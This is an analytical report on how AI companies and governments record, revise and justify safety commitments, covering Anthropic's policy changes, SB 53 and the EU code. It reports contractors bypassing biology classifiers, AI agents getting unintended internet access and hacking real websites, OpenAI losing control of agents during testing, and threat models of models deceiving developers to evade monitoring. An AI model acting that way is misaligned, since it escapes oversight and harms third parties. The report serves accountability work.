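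A contractor might have noticed that the models answered questions they would normally refuse, but could not have known that Anthropic hadn't intended this. In April 2026, however, an outside tip did lead Anthropic to a separate problem. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

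### Failures that only the company can report

An independent reviewer could in principle find hidden failures, but has little chance of doing so from the company's report alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not cover the section on biological weapons. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. To check the filters, a reviewer would have needed access to the systems themselves to compare the traffic that reached the models with the traffic that reached the classifiers.

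Anthropic gave a copy of Claude more access than METR had, letting it search internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, Claude reported that the account was largely faithful but that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It added that Anthropic could have published a version of an incident that the company had redacted in full. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. As Claude noted, a model made by the company is hardly an independent reviewer, but even this brief check turned up things that a reader of the report alone could not have found.

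For now, most such failures come to light only if the company looks for them and chooses to publish what it finds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses under its first policy, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late and not designing its tests in one area to establish the required safety buffer. Employees are better placed than any outsider to notice a filter that isn't running, and the updated noncompliance reporting policy that Anthropic published in March 2026 lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation.

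Companies can also overlook their own failures for a long time. Zvi cites an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, which it began after OpenAI had trouble with its own agents.

Disclosure is voluntary, so the most open company can look the worst in a count of known failures. Anthropic says it disclosed the problems with its filters partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. When The Next Web covered the report in August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The other companies may have checked and found nothing, or not checked at all.

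## Can changes to a commitment be traced to new evidence?

Companies have good reason to revise their frameworks, since AI models and the research on their dangers both change quickly. But a company may also loosen a rule because its next model would not meet it. In either case, outsiders at first see only a new version with different wording.

### What a reader needs to judge a revision

Suppose Larkfield raises its threshold for adding a virology filter. The old rule required a filter for any model that raised an attacker's chance of success above 3.5 in 10,000. The new rule allows up to 6 in 10,000. Larkfield's next model raises the chance to 5 in 10,000, so it is exempt from the filter only because the rule changed.

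That looks suspicious, but Larkfield might have a good reason. It tolerates five expected deaths a year, and it set the old threshold on the assumption that 20 people a year attempt an attack. If new police data suggest that only 10 do, a model right at the new threshold adds no more deaths than Larkfield has always tolerated:

*10 × (0.0006 − 0.0001) × 1,000 = 5*

If the estimate is still 20, the same model adds 10 deaths a year, and Larkfield has doubled its risk tolerance without telling anyone.

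To distinguish the two cases, a reader needs the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and the evidence behind that reason. It also helps to know which models were close to breaking the old rule when it changed, because the company had little to gain from loosening it if none were.

### How four companies record changes

Anthropic keeps the fullest record of the four. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), still the latest on 2 December, ends with a changelog covering every version since 2023. Anthropic also keeps the old versions on its website, with marked-up comparisons for the recent ones. The company promised at Seoul to publish its reasons for changes as well, but the policy requires it only to record how each version differs from the last.

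OpenAI explained its main changes when it published its second Preparedness Framework, but it never specified which criteria persuasion failed to meet. It published its two-condition reading of the safeguard rule in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, where someone comparing versions of the framework would miss it. Google DeepMind describes new versions in blog posts. The posts work well for large additions, such as its new tier of capability levels, but readers have to compare the texts themselves to find smaller changes.

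xAI removed thresholds that had appeared in its draft framework before it published the final version in August 2025. A draft isn't a promise, so xAI broke no commitment, but readers still lost numbers they could have held it to. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened commitments between versions without stating reasons.

Anthropic's changelog is detailed enough to test. The table covers its four most important changes since May 2025.

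| Version | Main change | Reason in the changelog | Model near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (14 May 2025) | More insiders left out of a security standard | An argument based on threat models | Claude Opus 4, released eight days later |
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Unilateral pause commitment dropped | A link to an announcement | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 3.3 (26 May 2026) | Novel-weapons threshold rewritten | One clause | Claude Mythos 5, released two weeks later |
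| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Automated-research threshold redefined | A full explanation | Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model |

None of these four entries cites a study, a test result or an incident.

### Version 2.2: which thieves to guard against

Version 2.2 changed a footnote about Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders working for themselves.

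Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger. For CBRN weapons, it worried mainly about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. Anthropic thought employees added little to this risk because few of them could steal the model's weights. For automated research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't require theft.

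Readers can test this argument, which most changelogs don't allow. Its weak point is that a single thief could post the weights online, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic also cited nothing it had learned since version 2.1, six weeks earlier. The changelog doesn't mention that Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the standard, was about to come out. The published reason would fit whether Anthropic reconsidered the threat while preparing for that release or found that it couldn't meet the old standard in time.

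### Version 3.0: the dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough, it would have to stop, whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split that commitment into two parts. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

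Its reason was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so a pause that would help if everyone joined could make the world less safe if only one careful company paused. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

This argument depends on how much more dangerous rivals become when one company pauses. Suppose Larkfield and four rivals each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. If Larkfield pauses, its own point is removed. But if each rival then adds another 0.3 points, the total rises to 5.2%. If each adds only 0.2, the total falls to 4.8%. Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate this effect, and the company conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the evidence for dropping the commitment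 was a forecast about competitors.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave a more practical account. He led the rewrite at Anthropic and had pushed for it for about a year. He felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, including by creating pressure to declare that dangerous capabilities were absent. He wrote that the rewrite was not a response to high risk from today's models or to a recent realization that regulation was unlikely.

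If finding a model dangerous would force a company to stop work, its assessors have a strong reason to find the model safe. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had little to gain from ruling it out here, because crossing the threshold mainly required a written case about misalignment, and it had already promised to write such reports.

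Experience of running a policy is a legitimate reason to change it, and is the closest thing to new evidence in the record of this revision. But outsiders can't check that experience. It could also support a different remedy, in which the company keeps the consequence and someone outside the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Karnofsky expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

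Critics reply that a commitment is worth having because it holds when the company would rather ignore it. Zvi argued this about thresholds in general in August. He said companies rushing to release a model will find rationalizations, so they should sometimes follow a rule that now looks foolish, even when doing so does them real harm. He accepts that rules may become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them in response to a pending event. That seems right, and version 3.0 would have had trouble meeting that bar, because Anthropic was preparing for a situation that didn't yet exist.

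The rewrite loosened some commitments, but it also added a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, which Anthropic believed several of its past models would already have crossed. Anthropic also kept some conditional promises to delay. If it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them or delay. But outsiders can rarely tell whether these conditions are met, and Anthropic admits that it often won't know either.

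In November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

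The pause counts against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the commitment so that it would never have to stop. But a voluntary pause is weaker than the old commitment in one respect, because a company can end it at any time without revising its policy or explaining what changed.

### Version 3.3: "significantly help" becomes "functionally substitute"

Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for models that help people develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The table compares the wording in version 3.0 with the current wording.

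| | Version 3.0 | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much help | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
| Who gets it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| How much harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
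| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording is looser because a model now has to give much more help before it crosses the threshold, but stricter because the weapon doesn't have to be as destructive. Anthropic gives one reason in its changelog, that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern".

Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to the old wording, so Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold, unless the weapons it could help with fell short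 of "far beyond" COVID-19.

One exercise suggests that the model was also close to the new threshold. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic countered that the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, though it said the model might be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

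The charitable reading of the change is that the old threshold was too vague to be useful. Almost any good model will "significantly help" a team of scientists by speeding up their reading, so the threshold should instead depend on whether the model removes the barrier that stops most groups. The new wording identifies that barrier and adds a baseline. Anthropic also didn't use the verdict to avoid safeguards. It gave Fable 5 new filters that block advanced biology research, and planned to give only vetted users access to Mythos 5's full biology abilities.

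On the less charitable reading, Anthropic changed the threshold as its models approached it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published seven weeks before the change, reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic was probably testing Mythos 5 by the time it rewrote the threshold. Zvi wrote that the company had "moved some goalposts", and worried that the new wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts and ignores other ways a model could help. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had also loosened biology safeguards on a public model in 2026.

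If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed the novel-weapons threshold, it would probably have had to report that it fell short of its own industry-wide recommendations, even with the filters in place. Its policy requires it to discuss, where relevant, whether it meets those recommendations for a threshold that has been crossed. For novel weapons, they would probably include the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic was still using its ASL-3 security, and it admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unguarded abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

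Both readings may be partly true, since people often notice that a rule is badly written when it is about to apply to them. Some evidence would help to separate them:

- **Dated drafts:** if Anthropic began the rewrite before it saw the first biology results for Mythos 5, or better still for Mythos Preview, the charitable reading becomes much more likely.
- **Verdicts under both wordings:** a statement of whether each model crossed the old threshold would show how much the change mattered.
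- **The source of the new threat model:** a study or expert review could support the claim that scarce expertise is the main barrier.
- **Results that would count as crossing:** if Anthropic named these in advance, readers could see whether it kept to the new line when a model reached it.

Anthropic could publish most of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Its August 2026 risk report has a short section on the new threshold, but the report came out more than eleven weeks after the threshold took effect.

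### Version 3.4: when does AI speed up AI research?

The automated-research threshold has changed more often. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the speed of progress. Anthropic said on its website that the revision did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

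Version 3.4 dealt with a harder case, in which progress holds steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as a shortage of computing power. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, AI improves ninefold in a year. Suppose that without AI tools the pace would have halved, so that AI improved only threefold in a year and took two years to improve ninefold (3 × 3 = 9). If the tools keep the improvement at ninefold a year, they have doubled the speed of research compared with what would otherwise have happened, even though the overall pace hasn't changed.

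Anthropic decided that AI help would not cross the threshold if a slowdown cancelled it out. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress may stay steady if the slowdown continues to offset the help. Zvi found the new wording harder to parse "but fine".

Anthropic explained this change better than the other recent ones, because it described the case that prompted the change, said how it would rule and gave its reasoning. Readers can therefore see what they might dispute. For example, if the slowdown came from a chip shortage, progress could speed up abruptly when the shortage ended, and the threshold would have given no warning. The entry still cites no evidence that either course is more likely. It also leaves open whether Anthropic's research was in this situation in July, so readers can't tell whether the change affected an actual verdict.

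Anthropic has since published a number that could make the next revision easier to judge. According to Zvi, its August risk report includes a test of how often a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a newer internal model scored 62.8%. If Anthropic raises or drops the 85% figure as its models get close, outsiders will be able to see the change.

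Anthropic already keeps this kind of record for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of a February goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the company's bug bounty participants combined. The entry includes the target date, the test for success, and the dates Anthropic met and removed the goal. It also identifies the evidence, a comparison with bug bounties that ran from April to September. No entry in the policy's own changelog since version 2.2 includes this much detail.

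## What do the laws require companies to put on record?

Companies keep most of the records described so far by choice, and a company could easily drop its changelog. Four legal texts now require companies to keep parts of the record: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law, and the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the two other American laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. The laws still differ in their details. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

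Companies sign the EU code, which is not itself a law, to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way.

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most duties only on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. Smaller developers only have to publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

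### What counts as a catastrophe in California

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
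- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. If 60 people killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to in separate conversations, the deaths would presumably count as 60 incidents, each far too small to qualify. An attack on a power grid might also fall outside the definition if a gang directed the model through every step, because people were overseeing the model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a wider definition of cyber risk, which includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

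The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no probability. An attack that killed 1,000 people, as in the Larkfield example, is clearly large enough, but the law doesn't determine whether Larkfield may accept 3.8 expected deaths a year, or even 38.

The legislature chose the risks, so a company doesn't have to explain why they are on the list. Someone tracing a commitment back to its origin would have to look at the legislature's reasons. The legislature's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and refer to a report on frontier AI that the governor had commissioned.

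### The duties, link by link

The table compares California's law with the EU code. The regulator in the EU column is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

| Link | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Named in the law, with no duty to justify the list | Identified by a set process, written down and sent to the regulator |
| Evidence | No explicit duty | Written down and sent to the regulator |
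| Threshold | Approach to setting thresholds published, with no duty to justify each level | Justified to the regulator |
| Verdict | Summary published at release; for internal use, a summary sent to the state | Justified to the regulator |
| Safeguard | General approach published, with a summary of the steps taken for each model | Described to the regulator |
| Revision | Published and justified within 30 days, if the change is material | Recorded in a changelog, with reasons, and sent to the regulator |
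| What the public gets | The framework and a report on each model, with redactions | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce the risk |

SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification only when it materially changes its framework or redacts something. Larkfield could therefore set its original threshold at 3.5 in 10,000 without giving a justification, but would have to publish one if it later moved the threshold to 6 in 10,000. The law doesn't set a standard for the justification, so a single clause, like the one Anthropic gave for rewriting its novel-weapons threshold, might be enough.

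A company may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, which preserves the evidence for anyone who later gains the right to see it.

The public learns least about models that companies use internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the bill became law. The change matters most for automated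 research, because much of the risk from it would arise inside the companies.

### Which incidents companies must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

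Four kinds of incident qualify. Three require actual harm: injury or death after someone tampers with or steals model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about, and injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out doesn't count.

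This list is narrow. For example, the law probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the failure of its biological-weapons filters on its contractor platforms. Anthropic found no resulting harm and people had misconfigured the system, so the failure doesn't seem to fit any of the four items.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. Nobody was hurt, so it would have to qualify as deception. It happened during evaluations, but those were designed to test hacking rather than deception, so the exception might not apply. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that its agents had deceived the company and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

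From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Outsiders won't see the individual reports, so they may learn roughly how many incidents there were but probably won't be able to connect one to a particular company's safeguard.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. But the legislature removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill. Contractors were among the few people who might have noticed that Anthropic's filters weren't running.

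### What the EU code asks for, and who reads it

The EU code requires more reasoning. A company that signs it must first list the risks its model could pose, drawing on research, past incidents and experience with similar models. It then decides which of these risks are systemic, based on factors such as how fast a harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Four risks always count as systemic, the same four that OpenAI's governance framework covers. For each systemic risk, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could occur.

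The company must also explain and justify how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. This normally means defining measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The company must allow a safety margin because its tests may underestimate the model. The code doesn't set a maximum number of expected deaths, so the company chooses its own tolerance, but it must defend that choice to a regulator.

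For each model, the company then writes a report on why the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI says it records a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold". Larkfield's justification might state that the filter is good enough as long as only about 20 people a year attempt an attack. An outsider who later saw evidence of 200 attempts would know that the verdict needed another look.

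But OpenAI promises only to document this justification, not to publish it. It describes its governance framework as the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU code requires. The summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and the public can't check whether the fuller version does.

California therefore requires companies to publish a record, but it includes few of the reasons for their commitments. The EU requires companies to give more of their reasons, but mostly only to the regulator, so the regulator may be able to trace a commitment back to the risk and evidence behind it when outsiders can't.

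### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each kept their voluntary framework and wrote a second one for regulators, though they could have satisfied these laws by rewriting the first.

When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI gives similar reasons for keeping its Preparedness Framework. It wants one document that can advance the science and change with its own practices, including those that go beyond legal requirements. That document can use different definitions and doesn't depend on how much computing power was used to train a model.

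These are fair reasons. The laws' definitions don't always match the dangers that worry a company most, and only the voluntary framework would cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power than SB 53's cutoff. A company might also hesitate to try new commitments if they were all legally binding.

The split makes commitments harder to trace, though, because whether OpenAI considers a harm severe can depend on which document you read. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would be far above the minimum in OpenAI's governance framework, which is just over 50 deaths, but below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in its Preparedness Framework.

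The more specific promises also tend to be in the document with less legal force. For example, OpenAI's rule about models that help novices make biological weapons is in the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework lists no particular safeguard for the matching tier, and only commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels".

SB 53 makes a company liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has named the governance framework as that framework. If OpenAI broke a rule that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it hadn't violated this part of the law. California could reply that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and that the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. It could also cite OpenAI's statement that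 the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, whether in its framework or elsewhere, including in a voluntary policy, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably protect Anthropic's February risk report, which gave too low a rating because the company didn't know that its filters were off.

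One advantage of the split is that the governance framework records who is responsible more clearly than many voluntary policies do. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in California, while the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for the EU. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document, and OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days.

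The company could solve much of the rest by naming, for each threshold in one document, its equivalent in the other, or stating that there is none.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The legislature had cut the maximum from $10 million. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin fining these developers.

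On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older, more general laws. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the suit alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning a harm to rights that the whole community shares. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the complaint's stated purpose, which is to enforce consumer protection laws and end the nuisance.

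Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while the maximum for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. But he also wants OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties, which may be one reason to use the older laws. Another may be that the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit SB 53's definition of an incident well.

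The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, at most about a third. The larger number came out only through an investigation, which included a subpoena in September. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, since many of the incidents may not have met SB 53's definition, and any reports to the state would have been confidential.

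Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

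The case could still affect safety commitments, because Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. If the court agrees, a company that puts its specific promises in a voluntary document will have less protection than it would under SB 53 alone.

### Should the law leave the content to companies?

SB 53 requires companies to address ten topics in their frameworks, including thresholds and the security of model weights, but lets the companies decide what to say about each. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

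Ziosi defends the approach, arguing that AI changes so fast that early regulation may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. The results can inform stricter rules later. One of the thirteen authors has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

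A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little. Suppose Larkfield promises to retest its virology filter every month and keep its score above 90%. If a test comes a week late, or the filter scores 88%, Larkfield has broken the law. A rival that promises to "apply mitigations as appropriate" can hardly break its promise. Anthropic once admitted finishing a set of evaluations three days late under its voluntary policy. If that deadline had been in an SB 53 framework, the admission could have led to a penalty, though presumably a small one.

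OpenAI's governance framework has some of the wording this argument predicts, such as that OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts. But SB 53 can't be the only cause of vague promises, because SaferAI found similar phrases in frameworks that companies wrote before the law took effect. The law gives companies another reason to be vague, but it isn't clear how much difference that makes.

Two things limit how vague a company can safely be. SB 53 also penalizes a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", so the attorney general could argue that an almost empty framework doesn't describe the company's approach to all ten topics. Customers and critics can also compare companies' frameworks. Neither limit is very strong without a standard for how detailed a framework should be, which Ziosi lists among the choices California still has to make.

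The EU code deals with the problem better on paper. It also lets companies define their own tiers, but they must justify the thresholds they choose, including vague ones. However, only the regulator sees most of the justification, so the public has to trust the regulator to reject a bad one.

Some companies now want the law to require more. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing, along with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, warned that the cost could create a "moat" around established developers, but said the protections might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).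 SB 53 already exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, so the cost to small rivals would depend on whether California kept that exemption.

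## Can government AI strategies be traced to identified risks?

Governments also make safety commitments, such as promises to test models, fund research or help industry fix software flaws. These usually appear in strategies whose main aim is economic growth or national power. An outsider can examine them much as they would a company's commitments, by checking whether each one names a risk, cites evidence for it and explains how the promised action would reduce it. It also helps to know which agency must act and by when, because when a promise is made by a whole government, it can easily happen that no agency takes responsibility for it.

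### Eight commitments from four documents

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for global dominance in AI, and safety is a small part of the plan. It gave federal agencies more than 100 directives, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, is shorter and deals mostly with cybersecurity.

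Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the 50 recommendations in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), and the prime minister endorsed them. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) is guidance rather than a strategy. A national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency team wrote it under the direction of the internet regulator, and most of its measures are for developers and users to carry out.

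The table takes two safety commitments from each.

| Document | Commitment | Risk named | Evidence for the risk | How the action would help | Owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Action Plan | Test frontier models for national security risks | Cyberattacks and CBRN or explosive weapons | None | American models preview what adversaries will soon have | A Commerce Department center, CAISI; no date |
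| US Action Plan | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Malicious people making harmful pathogens | None | Screening would catch dangerous customers | White House science office, for part of it; no date |
| US order, June 2026 | Build a classified test of models' hacking ability | "New national security considerations" | None | Not explained | Three departments; 60 days |
| US order, June 2026 | Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Software vulnerabilities | None | Agencies and companies would find and patch flaws together | Treasury; 30 days |
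| UK plan | Support and expand the AI Safety Institute | Serious risks, not specified | None | General terms only | Technology ministry; public dashboard |
| UK plan | Support tools and services for checking AI systems | Lack of trust, which slows adoption | None | Checks would build trust | Technology ministry; public dashboard |
| China's framework | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training | Spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | None | The measure matches a listed risk | Developers; no date |
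| China's framework | Keep AI under human control | Loss of control | None | The measure matches a listed risk | Developers and users; no date |

Most of these commitments name a risk, but none cites evidence for it. The governments may still have had some. The US plan raised the risk of biological weapons in July 2025, two months after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards because of the same risk, and research on it was already available to cite. A footnote would have been enough to show whether the government relied on a controlled trial, classified intelligence or a general worry.

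Strategies and presidential orders can reasonably be short, but a government could publish the evidence for them separately and refer to it. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell when the evidence no longer supports a commitment, or when the risk has grown so much that the commitment is no longer enough.

The British assurance commitment shows why it matters which problem a promise is meant to solve. The government wants better tools for checking AI systems mainly because people adopt technology they trust. If adoption rose without the tools, the government could drop them and still claim success, even if the systems were no safer.

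Readers can check whether Britain kept a commitment more easily than they can find out why it made one. A unit in the technology ministry tracks delivery and reports to the minister, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In January 2026, the UK government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions, and it has a public dashboard that tracks each action. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found slower progress on regulation, where the government had met only half of the recommendations.

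The US Action Plan gives no such dates for the commitments in the table. Akin Gump reported that White House officials expected agencies to implement the plan's policies within six to twelve months, but a single deadline for over 100 directives does little to help someone track one of them.

### An American threshold that the public can't read

The June 2026 order assigns responsibilities and deadlines more clearly than the other three documents. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing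 them to other trusted partners.

The order doesn't describe the danger. A one-page summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) is more specific and warns of models that can find unknown flaws, build working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. That is close to OpenAI's own cyber threshold, so the order probably has a reasonable threat model behind it, but an outsider has to find it in a separate document by different authors.

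The 30-day period is harder to trace. It was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the White House had postponed the signing amid worries about overregulation. Those worries may explain the cut, but the order gives no reason for either number. It includes no estimate of how long the government needs to test a model, or how long a hospital or power company needs to patch its systems.

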